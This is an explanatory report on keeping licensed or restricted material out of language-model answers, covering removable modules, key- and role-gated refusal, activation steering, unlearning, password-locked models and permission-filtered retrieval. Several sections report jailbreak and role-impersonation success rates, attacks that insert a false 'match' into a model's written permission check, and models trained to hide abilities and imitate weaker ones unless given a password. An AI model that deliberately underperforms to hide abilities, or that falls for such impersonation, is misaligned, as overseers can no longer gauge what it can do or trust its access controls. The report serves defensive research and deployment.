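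The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. GRAM did about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training computation. So did LoRA adapters added to a model trained only on general text. The researchers then tried to elicit the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the domain it was supposed to lack. GRAM and the adapters resisted this roughly as well as filtering did, but a model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of the material.

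GRAM and the adapters differed when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-weight model. The filtered model and the LoRA base had to treat unlabelled text as general, so they learned whatever restricted material was in it and scored 0.85 on the forbidden domains. GRAM, which runs and updates every module on an unlabelled batch, scored 0.60. This is likely due to absorption, in which a module that has become good at virology from labelled papers also takes up most of the learning from similar unlabelled papers. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99.

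Runs at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights suggest that the method works better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed domains but kept pace elsewhere, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to them. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any domain, which leaves less to remove. They ran only one model per method at 2 billion weights and above, and they have not tested frontier sizes. They also do not know whether instruction training would erode the separation, and BAR's trouble with frozen layers makes this question more pressing. They measure prediction loss, which may not reveal that the core has memorised a single article.

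GRAM's recommended settings are wrong for enforcing a licence. The developer lets the core learn from some restricted batches because this helps on permitted topics. On the children's stories, moving from none of these batches to all of them raised the ratio on permitted topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on switched-off topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A deployer that has promised to delete an archive should set the share of restricted batches the core learns from to zero and accept a somewhat weaker model.

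### Should the gate be learned?

In LOCKET, a small neural network called the gate chooses which module to use based on the user's credential. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, fine-tune two adapters on the same private documents, a revealing one on the original text and a defended one on a version with names and other personal details masked. An authorised organisation puts a secret key at the start of its prompt, and the system treats the key as a single special token. The base model processes this token, the gate uses the resulting numbers at that position to select an adapter, and the server loads it. If the key is wrong or missing, the gate selects the defended adapter.

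The gate correctly routed all 3,922 prompts in a stress test, including jailbreaks and corrupted keys. The researchers also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key opened the revealing adapter. These results come from the design as much as from the training. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the model's internal values at the first position.

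The defended adapter did less well. In one test, an attacker had to pick the right name from 50 candidates, where random guessing succeeds 2% of the time. On a small Llama model fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the attacker succeeded 29% of the time with the key and 12% without it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that LOCKET protects data only as well as the defended adapter does. For enforcing a licence, the better fallback would be an adapter that never trained on the documents, or no adapter.

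The learned gate seems to add little. It reads one token and recognises one key, which is in effect a password lookup. Ordinary server code can do the same lookup exactly, log it, and revoke a credential by deleting a line in a database, whereas LOCKET has to replace the key's embedding and refit the gate. The gate also takes about 18 milliseconds, which is under 4% of the total response time but 42% to 50% of the wait for the first token. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say that conventional permission checks usually sit outside the model and can be combined with theirs. But the server loads the adapter in either case, so it may as well make the decision.

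A learned router is useful for a different job, picking the most helpful modules for each token, as FlexOlmo's does. The server can restrict the choice first:

```
allowed = {public module}
if user subscribes AND date is before 1 January 2028: add archive module
if user is in the legal department:                   add contracts module
run the model, with the router choosing only among the allowed modules
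```

Then no prompt, however strange, can make the router pick a module that the server has not loaded.

### Blending two models instead of switching one

Switching a module off also discards harmless things it learned, such as how a company words its emails. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) is designed to keep those and suppress only the secrets. It divides an organisation's departments into two groups and trains one model on each group's documents. Both models run on every request, and the system combines their probabilities so that a token is likely only if it is likely under both models.

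Suppose someone in marketing types "The late-delivery penalty is". The model trained on the contracts rates "4%" as 100 times as probable as a typical token, and the other model rates it as twice as probable. The ordinary average of these ratios is 51, so the system reveals the penalty. The harmonic mean is 3.9 and the minimum is 2, so with either one, "4%" is not much more likely than any other figure. When a lawyer asks, the system uses a version of the second model further trained on the legal department's documents, so both models favour the right answer.

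Segal and colleagues also prove a limit on leakage. They define a token's exposure as how much more the blend favours it, relative to a typical token, than one of the two models does. If the two models' ratings differ by a factor of D on average, blending by the minimum keeps every token's exposure to at most √D, and no other blending method can guarantee a lower limit. In their experiments, the highest exposure was 4.69 with DOMBA's methods and 1.3 × 10¹⁰ with ordinary averaging.

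They tested it on a 117-million-weight model from 2018, chosen because it knew little about their test data, with films and types of recipe standing in for departments. On recipes that a user was entitled to, perplexity was 16.9, compared with 15.6 for an unprotected model and 27.9 for a model trained only on that department. An attack that tried to tell real secrets from decoys scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on films, compared with above 0.8 against the unprotected models. Guessing would score 0.5. Running two models roughly doubles the computation for each answer. The main condition is that the two groups share no secrets. If the finance department also keeps copies of the contracts, finance has to go in the same group as legal, and if every department in a company shares something with the next, there may be no valid way to divide them. A publisher's articles would be even harder to separate,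 because other people quote them everywhere.

### What switching off leaves behind

How much survives a removal depends first on which weights the restricted data was able to change.

| Design | Weights the restricted data can change | Switching it off | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | The owner's module and its router row | Delete both | 37 billion weights |
| BAR | The owner's module, and shared layers in later stages | Delete the module; shared layers keep their changes | Five experts, 7-billion-weight base |
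| GRAM | The module, and the core on some batches | Set the module's m to 0 | 5 billion weights |
| LOCKET | The adapters only | Load the defended adapter | 8 billion weights |
| DOMBA | One or both models | No switch; secrets known to one model become unlikely | 117 million weights |

Shi and colleagues required that removing a module completely remove its data, and FlexOlmo's design meets that requirement. But the guarantee covers only the owner's copy of the data, and other copies may exist elsewhere. Suppose the publisher's report on the dock strike also ran in 40 regional papers, and readers pasted it into forums. If the base model trained on those pages, it may have memorised the report without training on the publisher's archive. Because memorisation increases with repetition, the articles the publisher most wants removed are the ones most likely to remain. Shi and colleagues removed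 news from their public data with a classifier that sorts whole documents by type, which would probably have classified a forum thread containing a pasted article as something else.

GRAM handles missing labels better than filtering does, but it doesn't solve this problem. A score of 0.60 measures average prediction across a domain, and GRAM's core also trains on the unlabelled batches. A deployer starting from an existing base model might instead try to move that model's knowledge into removable experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) did this with hazardous biology in the Qwen3.5 model. The model scored 80.8% on a multiple-choice test with the experts in place and 32.4% without them, against 25% for guessing. Its general knowledge score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reciting an article, so the result is only suggestive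 for copyright.

Another limit, which Roland and colleagues list first, is that abilities overlap. If a module mostly learns what the core has to learn anyway, it may not be possible to separate them cleanly. This is mostly harmless for the publisher, since it doesn't own the fact that the strike took place and rival papers covered it too. The company has more to lose, because its lawyers' contracts might sit in a separate module while the sales team's emails, which discuss the same penalty clauses, sit in the shared weights.

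Users with several permissions pose a different problem. With two adapters on, the layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x, but each adapter was trained with W alone, so neither has adjusted to the other's contribution. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight experiment, switching on all four LoRA adapters together worsened performance in every category, while GRAM's virology score held steady with all its modules on. The researchers cannot yet explain why GRAM combines better. A lawyer who also subscribes to the archive would therefore get worse answers from an adapter-based assistant than a colleague with only one of the two permissions. The deployer could run one adapter per request, or train a joint adapter for people with both permissions, but would have to remove the joint adapter when either licence ended.

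### The publisher's archive, from signing to expiry

The publisher's licence covers summaries and short quotations but, in the RSL file sketched earlier, prohibits training. Training a module would need a new clause that permits training only in weights the deployer can delete. An archive of 300,000 articles of about 700 tokens each would contain about 210 million tokens. That is five times what each GRAM module trained on, but only 0.4% of the 50 billion tokens that each FlexOlmo owner used, so an adapter or a small module would be a better fit than a full expert. The deployer should also limit repeated passes over the text to reduce memorisation.

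Before training the module, the deployer should test how much of the publisher's archive the base model already holds by prompting it with the openings of the publisher's articles. Deleting the module later will not remove this text from the base model. If the base model holds a lot of the archive, the two sides would do better to learn this before they sign than when the licence ends, because the publisher may insist on a base model whose developer has removed copies of its articles.

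While the licence runs, the server code above enforces the subscriber and date conditions. The module does not enforce the 50-word limit, and turning it on makes long verbatim quotations more likely, so the output still needs a filter. The module also can't separate one article from another, so if a freelance contributor withdraws a single essay, the deployer has to retrain the module without it, though this takes far less compute than retraining the base model.

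At the end of 2027 the date condition becomes false and the server stops loading the module. The deployer then deletes the file and its router row, if it has one, along with backups, copies on other servers and any version with the adapter merged into the base weights. It should have rehearsed the removal beforehand, because Cheng and colleagues' results show that a careless removal can ruin the model for everyone who remains. After the deletion, it repeats the extraction test and compares the result with the one from before signing. If the lyrics in the GEMA case had existed only in a module like this, deleting it would have done much to meet the Munich court's order to stop storing them. When the material is in shared weights, the deployer has to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the material.

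Material from the archive can remain in use after the licence ends. Saved conversations may contain quotations from it. If the deployer has trained the next version of its base model on subscribers' conversations, what the module learned has also passed into the shared weights, and switching the module off does not remove it. The licence should forbid such training from the start, and the deployer should record which modules were on for each answer so that it can exclude answers produced with the archive module on from its training data.

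## Making one shared model withhold what a user may not have

Deleting a module does not remove copies of the publisher's articles that the base model learned from other sources, and retraining a large model without them is expensive. Developers have therefore tried to change how the model behaves while leaving the material in the shared weights. Some train or steer the model to answer people who hold a permission and refuse everyone else. Others use unlearning, which tries to make the model behave as if it had never seen the material. Unlearning suits a licence that has ended for everybody.

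### A secret key in the prompt

A chat service usually puts its own instructions in front of the user's message, in a part of the input known as the system prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, trained models to look there for a secret key, a string of ten random tokens. They used preference training, in which the training program compares two answers to a question and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. Which answer counted as better depended on the key:

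```
key + restricted question      full answer beats refusal
restricted question alone      refusal beats full answer
any other question             full answer beats refusal
```

One experiment restricted medical knowledge, represented by about 7,320 exchanges from an online medical forum. The other restricted information about 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a dataset made for testing unlearning. The researchers first taught the models about all 200, so that the models had restricted information to withhold.

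Liu and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, which can look good even when a model leaks, because it should answer most of the test questions. The leakage rates calculated from these figures were below 1% on medicine for all three Llama models. On the invented authors, they were about 1% for Llama 2 13B, 11% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for Llama 2 7B. This is probably because a medical question is easy to recognise, whereas a question about a restricted author looks just like one about a permitted author. The publisher's archive is closer to the invented authors, since a question about a strike could concern the archive or a rival paper.

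The models also refused every time when the researchers tried wrong keys of three lengths, ten of each. A subscriber sharing the key is a much bigger risk than someone guessing it, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys. The key is fixed during training, so replacing a leaked one means training again. A single key also gives only two levels of access. A deployer could have its server insert the key after login and never show it to the user. The key would then do the same job as an open label such as "role: lawyer", except that a user who doesn't know the key can't type it.

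### Writing the user's role into the prompt

Open labels are easier to change than a trained key, if the model follows them. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using questions about databases. They gave each database in two existing collections, Spider and BIRD, four roles with different levels of access. The model had to write a database query if the user's role could see every table and column the answer needed, and otherwise reply "Access Denied".

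One study compared three designs. In the simplest, one model read the permissions and decided in a single step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. The third used an adapter fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The study scored refusals by F1, which is high only if a model refuses most of what it should and little else. On Spider, Mistral 7B scored 0.60 in a single step, 0.87 with the separate check and 0.93 after fine-tuning.

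The fine-tuned model, trained on Spider, did much worse on BIRD's unfamiliar databases. Its score fell to 0.66, compared with 0.82 for the separate check. It let through 19% of the forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were mistakes. Every design also did worse as the policies got longer. A pipeline that used GPT-4o-mini for both steps scored 0.90 with short policies and 0.69 with long ones.

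Ordinary software can check a database query against a user's permissions without error, and Klisura and colleagues used a rule-based program to produce the correct answers. A model's judgement would matter more for a summary or a report, where no such program exists, but the researchers warn that their results may not apply to open-ended writing.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write out a permission check before it answers. The system prompt lists the user's permission labels, and retrieved documents and tools carry labels too. The model writes down which permission the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. If the marketing employee asked the invented assistant for the penalty clause, it would write something like "needs legal; has marketing; mismatch" and then refuse. The training examples include users with the right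 permission, users with the wrong one and users with none.

The method mostly preserved accuracy for entitled users. On questions about hazardous knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8%, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell more on MMLU, a broad exam with 57 subjects, where Mistral 7B scored 57.0% instead of 67.3%. The researchers then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, on the hazardous-knowledge questions. When the user had the wrong permission, no attack succeeded on more than 0.27% of the questions, or two out of 732. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, was less reliable at withholding answers from users with no permission, answering 6.5% of their questions without any attack and 9.1% under the most effective one.

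Li and colleagues also report that SudoLM leaked almost everything on some models when the user had the wrong permission. But their version uses plain permission labels in the system prompt instead of the original secret key, so the result is little evidence about the original method.

In another experiment, they inserted a false judgement, such as a mismatch, into the written check of a request that should have succeeded. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the check does control the answer. This also makes it an obvious target for attackers, who would try to insert a false "match". A deployer using this method should not let users write the opening of the model's reply.

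Chain-of-Authorization depends on identifying which permission a question requires. That was simple in the experiments because each question came with a subject label, such as biology. Text memorised in shared weights has no label showing who owns it, so the model has to guess the source from the question, and a question like "What happened in the dock strike?" doesn't point to any one newspaper. The method fits retrieved documents better because the deployer can label each one.

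### Steering the model's internal activations

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces noticeably different activations in the middle layers under different user permissions. Their method uses these differences without any training. For each department, it averages the activations from a set of sample questions to get an anchor.

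When a request arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the anchor of the user's own department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system moves the activations h towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the forbidden ones:

```
new h = h + 0.6 × (own anchor − h) − 0.02 × Σ(forbidden anchor − h)
```

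Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses just one. Suppose the marketing anchor is 2, the legal anchor is 10, and a marketing employee's question produces 8. The new value is 8 − 3.6 − 0.04 = 4.36, which is much closer to the marketing anchor. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 95% of permitted requests fall below it, so the system steers or refuses about one permitted request in 20.

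Zhang and colleagues tested steering on 11,000 synthetic questions from five departments, using three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The rate at which restricted terms appeared in answers fell from between 2.5% and 4.7% to between 0.5% and 0.9%, so the headline reduction of up to 86.5% is relative to an already low rate. The tests with users who pretended to have another role are more informative. Their prompts succeeded 28% to 31% of the time when the only defence was rules in the system prompt, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering made responses 10% to 25% slower. They tested only single questions, and acknowledge that a user could accumulate information over a longer conversation.

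Permit, a related method, learns a small correction for each permission level. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences between permission levels lie along a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions account for 80% of the variation. Permit changes the activations only within a small set of learned directions, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

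The test used about 16,000 documents from a simulated healthcare system. The prompt already contained the relevant record, and the user's level determined which fields the model was allowed to reveal. The table shows the share of answers that leaked restricted information.

| Control | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
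| Permit, stronger version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With Permit, Llama answered questions about permitted information almost as well as the unprotected model, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.85. When users told Llama to pretend they were administrators, it leaked in 1% of cases with Permit and 14% with the written rules. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe Permit as an addition to ordinary access control. If software can find the forbidden fields, it is safer to delete them before the record reaches the model.

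### Can a user forge the role?

These methods all rely on a login system or some other source outside the model to establish who the user is. They differ in how the user's role then reaches the model.

| Method | How the model receives the role | What a user could do by typing |
|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Secret key in the system prompt | Use a key that an authorised user has shared |
| Role-conditioned refusals | Role and rules in the prompt | Claim another role and hope the model believes it |
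| Chain-of-Authorization | Labels in the system prompt | Imitate a label, or try to influence the written check |
| Activation-Space Anchored Access Control | The system picks the anchor | Cannot change the anchor, but can still try to influence the answer |
| Permit | The system picks the learned correction | Cannot change the correction, but can still try to influence the answer |

The server should take the user's role from the login, never from the conversation. If it infers the role from a message like "I'm in the legal department", every method in the table fails. Steering has an advantage over written labels because nothing the user types can change which anchor or correction the server applies. But the user's text still affects the activations that the server corrects, so impersonation sometimes works even with steering.

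A low leakage rate is less reassuring when a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next. But a determined user also learns from each refusal, and most of these tests didn't measure this because they used a fixed list of attacks. Limiting how often an account can ask for restricted material would help with both repeated attempts and learning from refusals.

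### Unlearning after a licence ends

At the end of 2027 the publisher's permission expires for everyone, so the deployer no longer needs to tell users apart. Unlearning starts with a forget set, here the publisher's articles, and a retain set of other text whose quality the deployer wants to preserve. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, continues training with this objective:

```
minimise: (prediction error on retain set) − (prediction error on forget set)
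```

One unlearning method trains the model to predict the archive less accurately while trying to keep it good at everything else. The error on the archive can grow without limit, and the model can lose its general ability to write. Newer methods often work on the activations instead. For example, random misdirection pushes the activations for forgotten text in a random direction, so later layers can't use them.

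Researchers measure the result by comparing what the model lost on the forgotten topic with what it lost elsewhere. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used this score:

```
score = (drop on forgotten topic − drop in general ability)
        ÷ (original topic score − score from guessing)
```

A score of 0 means nothing has changed, and 1 means the model can only guess on the topic but is otherwise as good as before. The best of eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B scored 0.96. It reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 64% to 61%. Another method, gradient difference, scored 0.17 because it badly damaged the model's writing.

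A publisher should mainly care whether a model can recite the forgotten text, because the publisher does not own the facts in it. A multiple-choice test is therefore the wrong measure. MUSE, a set of tests built from news and books, measures recitation separately from the ability to answer questions about the text. The studio needs a broader test. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most unlearning tests look for near-exact copies, and that a model can pass them while still producing material derived from the forgotten work, such as fan fiction.

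Concept removal is a form of unlearning for image generators. The developer fine-tunes the generator so that a prompt naming the concept produces the picture it would have drawn for a more neutral prompt. A request for the studio's character by name might then produce an ordinary cartoon animal. This mainly breaks the link between the name and the picture. A user may still get the character by describing its ears, gloves and colours, so the studio would need to test with descriptions as well as names. Removal would also affect all users, including those with permission to make personal pictures, unless the deployer kept the character in a separate adapter.

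### Why a little further training brings the material back

Che and colleagues next tried to recover the biology knowledge, including by further training, and could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Seven of the eight models returned to between 57% and 71% on the biology questions under the most effective change to the model. The eighth reached only 36%, but it could barely write a fluent answer.

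Two papers from 2026 show the same pattern. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that two versions that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the forgotten topics. The versions that recovered little had already collapsed. *BLADE* introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test combining forgetting with answer quality, compared with 0.83 for its closest rival. Both methods did worse when the researchers trained the models again on the forgotten material.

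Part of this is expected, since any model can learn a text it is trained on. A fair test therefore has to separate recovery from fresh learning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) gives the same retraining to the unlearned model and to a reference model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it had kept some of the material.

Another way to test unlearning is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and test it on the rest. This gave the best evidence that unlearning can last. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget facts on five topics, retrained it on two of them and asked about the other three. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly. Storing the weights at lower precision did not bring the facts back either. However, the test covered few facts, and the method may not work as well on 300,000 newspaper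 articles.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training often reverses unlearning. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many others. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions, where further training easily undoes the changes. The paper's method changes the minor directions instead, and models treated with it recovered much less of the removed knowledge when retrained.

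Two studies disagree on how closely new training text must resemble the forgotten material to restore it. *BLUR* (2025) reports that training on harmless general text restored some biology knowledge, while *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few related samples restored everything and unrelated samples did not. They used different unlearning methods, which may explain the disagreement. To be safe, a deployer should assume that any routine update could bring back some of the archive and repeat its extraction tests after each one.

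Operators often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and reduce running costs. This step, known as quantization, can partly undo unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a new unlearning method on MUSE's news articles. When the weights were reduced to four bits each, the score for verbatim recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of the articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. The recall score was still low, but deployers should test the compressed version that users will get.

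Unlearning can also damage what the deployer wanted to keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to treat words from the forget set as a trigger, so their answers to harmless questions got worse when those words appeared. After unlearning the dock-strike articles, the assistant might answer any question about that port badly, even one based on another newspaper's report.

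### Hidden abilities and the password test

The survey also cites a comparison which concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. The hiding is hard to prove from an unlearned model alone, since nobody knows exactly what is left inside it. Password-locked models solve this, because the researchers hide the ability themselves and know it is there.

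Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The models had about 7 billion weights, and the four main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Someone without the password would conclude from the answers that the model was bad at these tasks.

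The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Recovering the ability to answer multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information.

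Unlocking one ability also tended to unlock others. Training on one area of maths restored performance in the rest, often even when the researchers had locked different areas with different passwords, although the effect varied more on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that giving the invented assistant separate keys for the archive and the contracts might not keep the two apart if somebody could fine-tune the model.

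When there were no good examples to learn from, the researchers tried to unlock the model by rewarding correct answers. This worked if the locked model already got some answers right, but failed in maths when the model started out too weak to find any. In a toy experiment, unlocking a small model took two to four times as much data if they had locked it from the start of training rather than afterwards.

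These experiments hid skills, whereas a newspaper archive is text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence for text. It compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The original model could reproduce most of the book text tested, and the instruction-trained one far less. Further fine-tuning on other books restored much of this ability. Cooper's objection that the study counts very short matches applies to the size of these figures, but the study used the same measure at all three stages, so the fall and the recovery are probably real.

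### When suppression may be enough

Most users of the invented assistant can send it messages but can't train it, so material that only training can recover may be out of their reach. Che and colleagues' results give this some support. The best of their five prompt-based attacks raised accuracy on questions about the unlearned biology material by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the unlearning method. Changing the model itself raised it by 31 to 47 points for seven of the eight methods.

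| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Testing five known attacks establishes only the minimum a user can recover, because someone may later find a better prompt. Che and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate, because fine-tuning attacks outperformed prompt attacks in their experiments. By that standard, all three methods in the table look weak.

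The argument also fails if the deployer lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, because fine-tuning may undo the suppression. A deployer relying on suppression should either not offer fine-tuning or offer it only on a base model that was never trained on the material. Otherwise, each customer's fine-tuned version would need its own extraction tests.

Suppression also doesn't settle the rightsholder's legal claim. Like an output filter, it leaves the material in the weights, so it may not satisfy a court order against storing the material, such as the Munich court's.

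### The archive and the contracts in one model

The server's check on who may retrieve the company's contracts should remain the main control. A permission label in the system prompt is still useful as a second check in case a document reaches the wrong conversation.

The archive is harder to withhold, because the base model may already have memorised parts of it. While the licence runs, the server could tell the model whether the user subscribes, and the developer could train the model to refuse non-subscribers' requests for the publisher's text. Suppose 2,000 non-subscribers a day ask for an article that the model has memorised. At a leakage rate of 1%, 20 would get it, and at 11%, the rate measured for SudoLM with Llama 3 on the invented authors, 220 would. Most publishers would not accept either rate, so the service also needs a filter that compares answers with the archive.

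When the licence ends, the deployer can delete the archive module and apply unlearning to any licensed text the base model holds. The forget set should contain the articles that the extraction tests recovered, and the retain set should include other newspapers' coverage of the same events, so that unlearning the publisher's articles doesn't also remove facts about the dock strike.

To find out whether the articles are gone, the deployer would ideally compare its model with one that was never trained on them, but it is unlikely to have one. It could instead use articles that the publisher ran after the base model's training ended, much as Cooper and colleagues used a newer book to test for memorisation. The deployer would briefly train a test copy of the model on the openings of some old and some new articles. If the copy then completes the old articles far more accurately, the original model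 had retained them.

If the old articles come back, the deployer should tell the publisher that it has suppressed them, not deleted them. The publisher can then decide whether to accept suppression, with fine-tuning disabled and an output filter in place, or to insist that the next base model be trained without its articles.

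## Controlling which documents and tools reach the model

A model can't disclose a document that it never receives. In the invented assistant, the model receives a contract only when the service adds it to a request. System prompt rules and the activation steering described earlier act only after the text has reached the model, so they can't give the same guarantee.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program usually first splits each document into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and the service stores these vectors in an index. When a user asks a question, the service turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and pastes their text into the prompt.

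Nothing in this search depends on who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured the effect with 300 synthetic documents divided among finance, engineering and legal tenants, meaning separate groups on one shared system. They asked 300 questions about one tenant's documents from another tenant's account. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions brought back at least one forbidden passage. None did when the system applied this rule:

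```
return passage d to user u only if
    relevance(question, d) > threshold
    AND policy(u, d) = permit
```

The rule added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompts that claimed another role or told the system to ignore its instructions. None retrieved a forbidden passage, because the rule runs in ordinary code that the prompt can't influence. They were testing their own software on invented documents, but the result follows from the design and should hold wherever all access to the documents goes through the rule.

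### Before or after the search

The rule takes u from the login, and a request with no user attached should get only public documents. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, has worked this way since Microsoft changed the default in November 2025. Microsoft acknowledges that two earlier preview versions from 2025 returned every document when an application sent no user token.

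The service can check permissions before it searches or afterwards. Suppose the company has 50,000 passages and the marketing employee may read 500 of them, or 1%. A system that searches first might fetch the 20 closest passages and then discard the forbidden ones. If her permissions are unrelated to the topic, an average of 0.2 passages will remain, and about four searches in five will return nothing. Arceo and Narsing found the same effect on a database that could only filter afterwards. The top five results contained 100% of the right passages in a collection of 100 passages, but only 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid the problem.

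Filtering late is also riskier, because unauthorised text leaves the database before the check runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of retrieval defences, cite a test in which searching before filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts passages that reached the application before the filter, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter let no unauthorised text reach users. But with late filtering, a single bug in the application is enough to leak the text. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries and measured a leakage rate of 0.2%, compared with zero when the database itself enforced the rule.

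A deployer can also build a separate index for each role, which needs no filter. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that this takes more storage, because the system keeps 12 copies of a passage that 12 roles may read. Only one department may read the contracts, so a separate index for them would take almost no extra storage.

### Permissions copied into the index

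Documents are often stored in one system and the search index in another, so the index needs its own copy of each document's permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers did this for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. An ingestion program reads each file and the list of people and groups who may open it, including permissions inherited from its folder. Because names and email addresses can change, the program converts them to permanent IDs and stores these with every passage. When somebody searches, the service keeps only passages whose lists contain the ID of that person or one of their groups.

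If a file's owner removes someone's access in SharePoint, that person can still get the text through the assistant until the ingestion program next updates the copied permissions. This could take a full day if the program runs nightly. The engineers suggest triggering an update whenever a permission changes and running the program more often for sensitive files. Their customer accepted a limited delay.

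The delay in revoking access can be much shorter if owners grant access to groups instead of individuals, because Azure AI Search looks up a user's groups when she searches. If a contract's permissions list only the legal department and she leaves the department, she loses access as soon as the lookup reflects the move. If they also list her by name, she keeps access until the next ingestion run, because the service returns a document when any one of its permission lists matches. Long lists of names are also a problem because Microsoft reads at most 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and warns that the service might not enforce the rest. If the permission check fails altogether, the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results, which is the right choice for contracts.

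The index also needs protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication, and that an attacker can reconstruct most of a passage's text from its vector. Anyone who can read the index can therefore recover most of the documents' text, whatever permissions the assistant applies.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot applies permissions

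Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Microsoft builds one index for each customer organisation, but shows a user results only from files she can already open. When she types a prompt, Copilot searches the organisation's data with her permissions, adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the combined text to the language model and returns the answer. According to Microsoft, Copilot never has access to all of the organisation's data when it acts for a user.

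Copilot therefore inherits any mistakes in the existing permissions. A salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open may have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look, and a good search engine makes it easy to find. Microsoft advises customers to narrow access and lets administrators exclude a SharePoint site from search.

Permission to open a file doesn't always include permission to have Copilot use it. Encrypted files carry usage rights, including VIEW, which lets a user read the text, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy it. Microsoft says that if a user has VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise the file but may link to it. Administrators can also write data loss prevention policies that stop Copilot from processing files and emails with a chosen label, such as "Highly Confidential". Microsoft says that a blocked item can still appear in the answer's citations,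 and that policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

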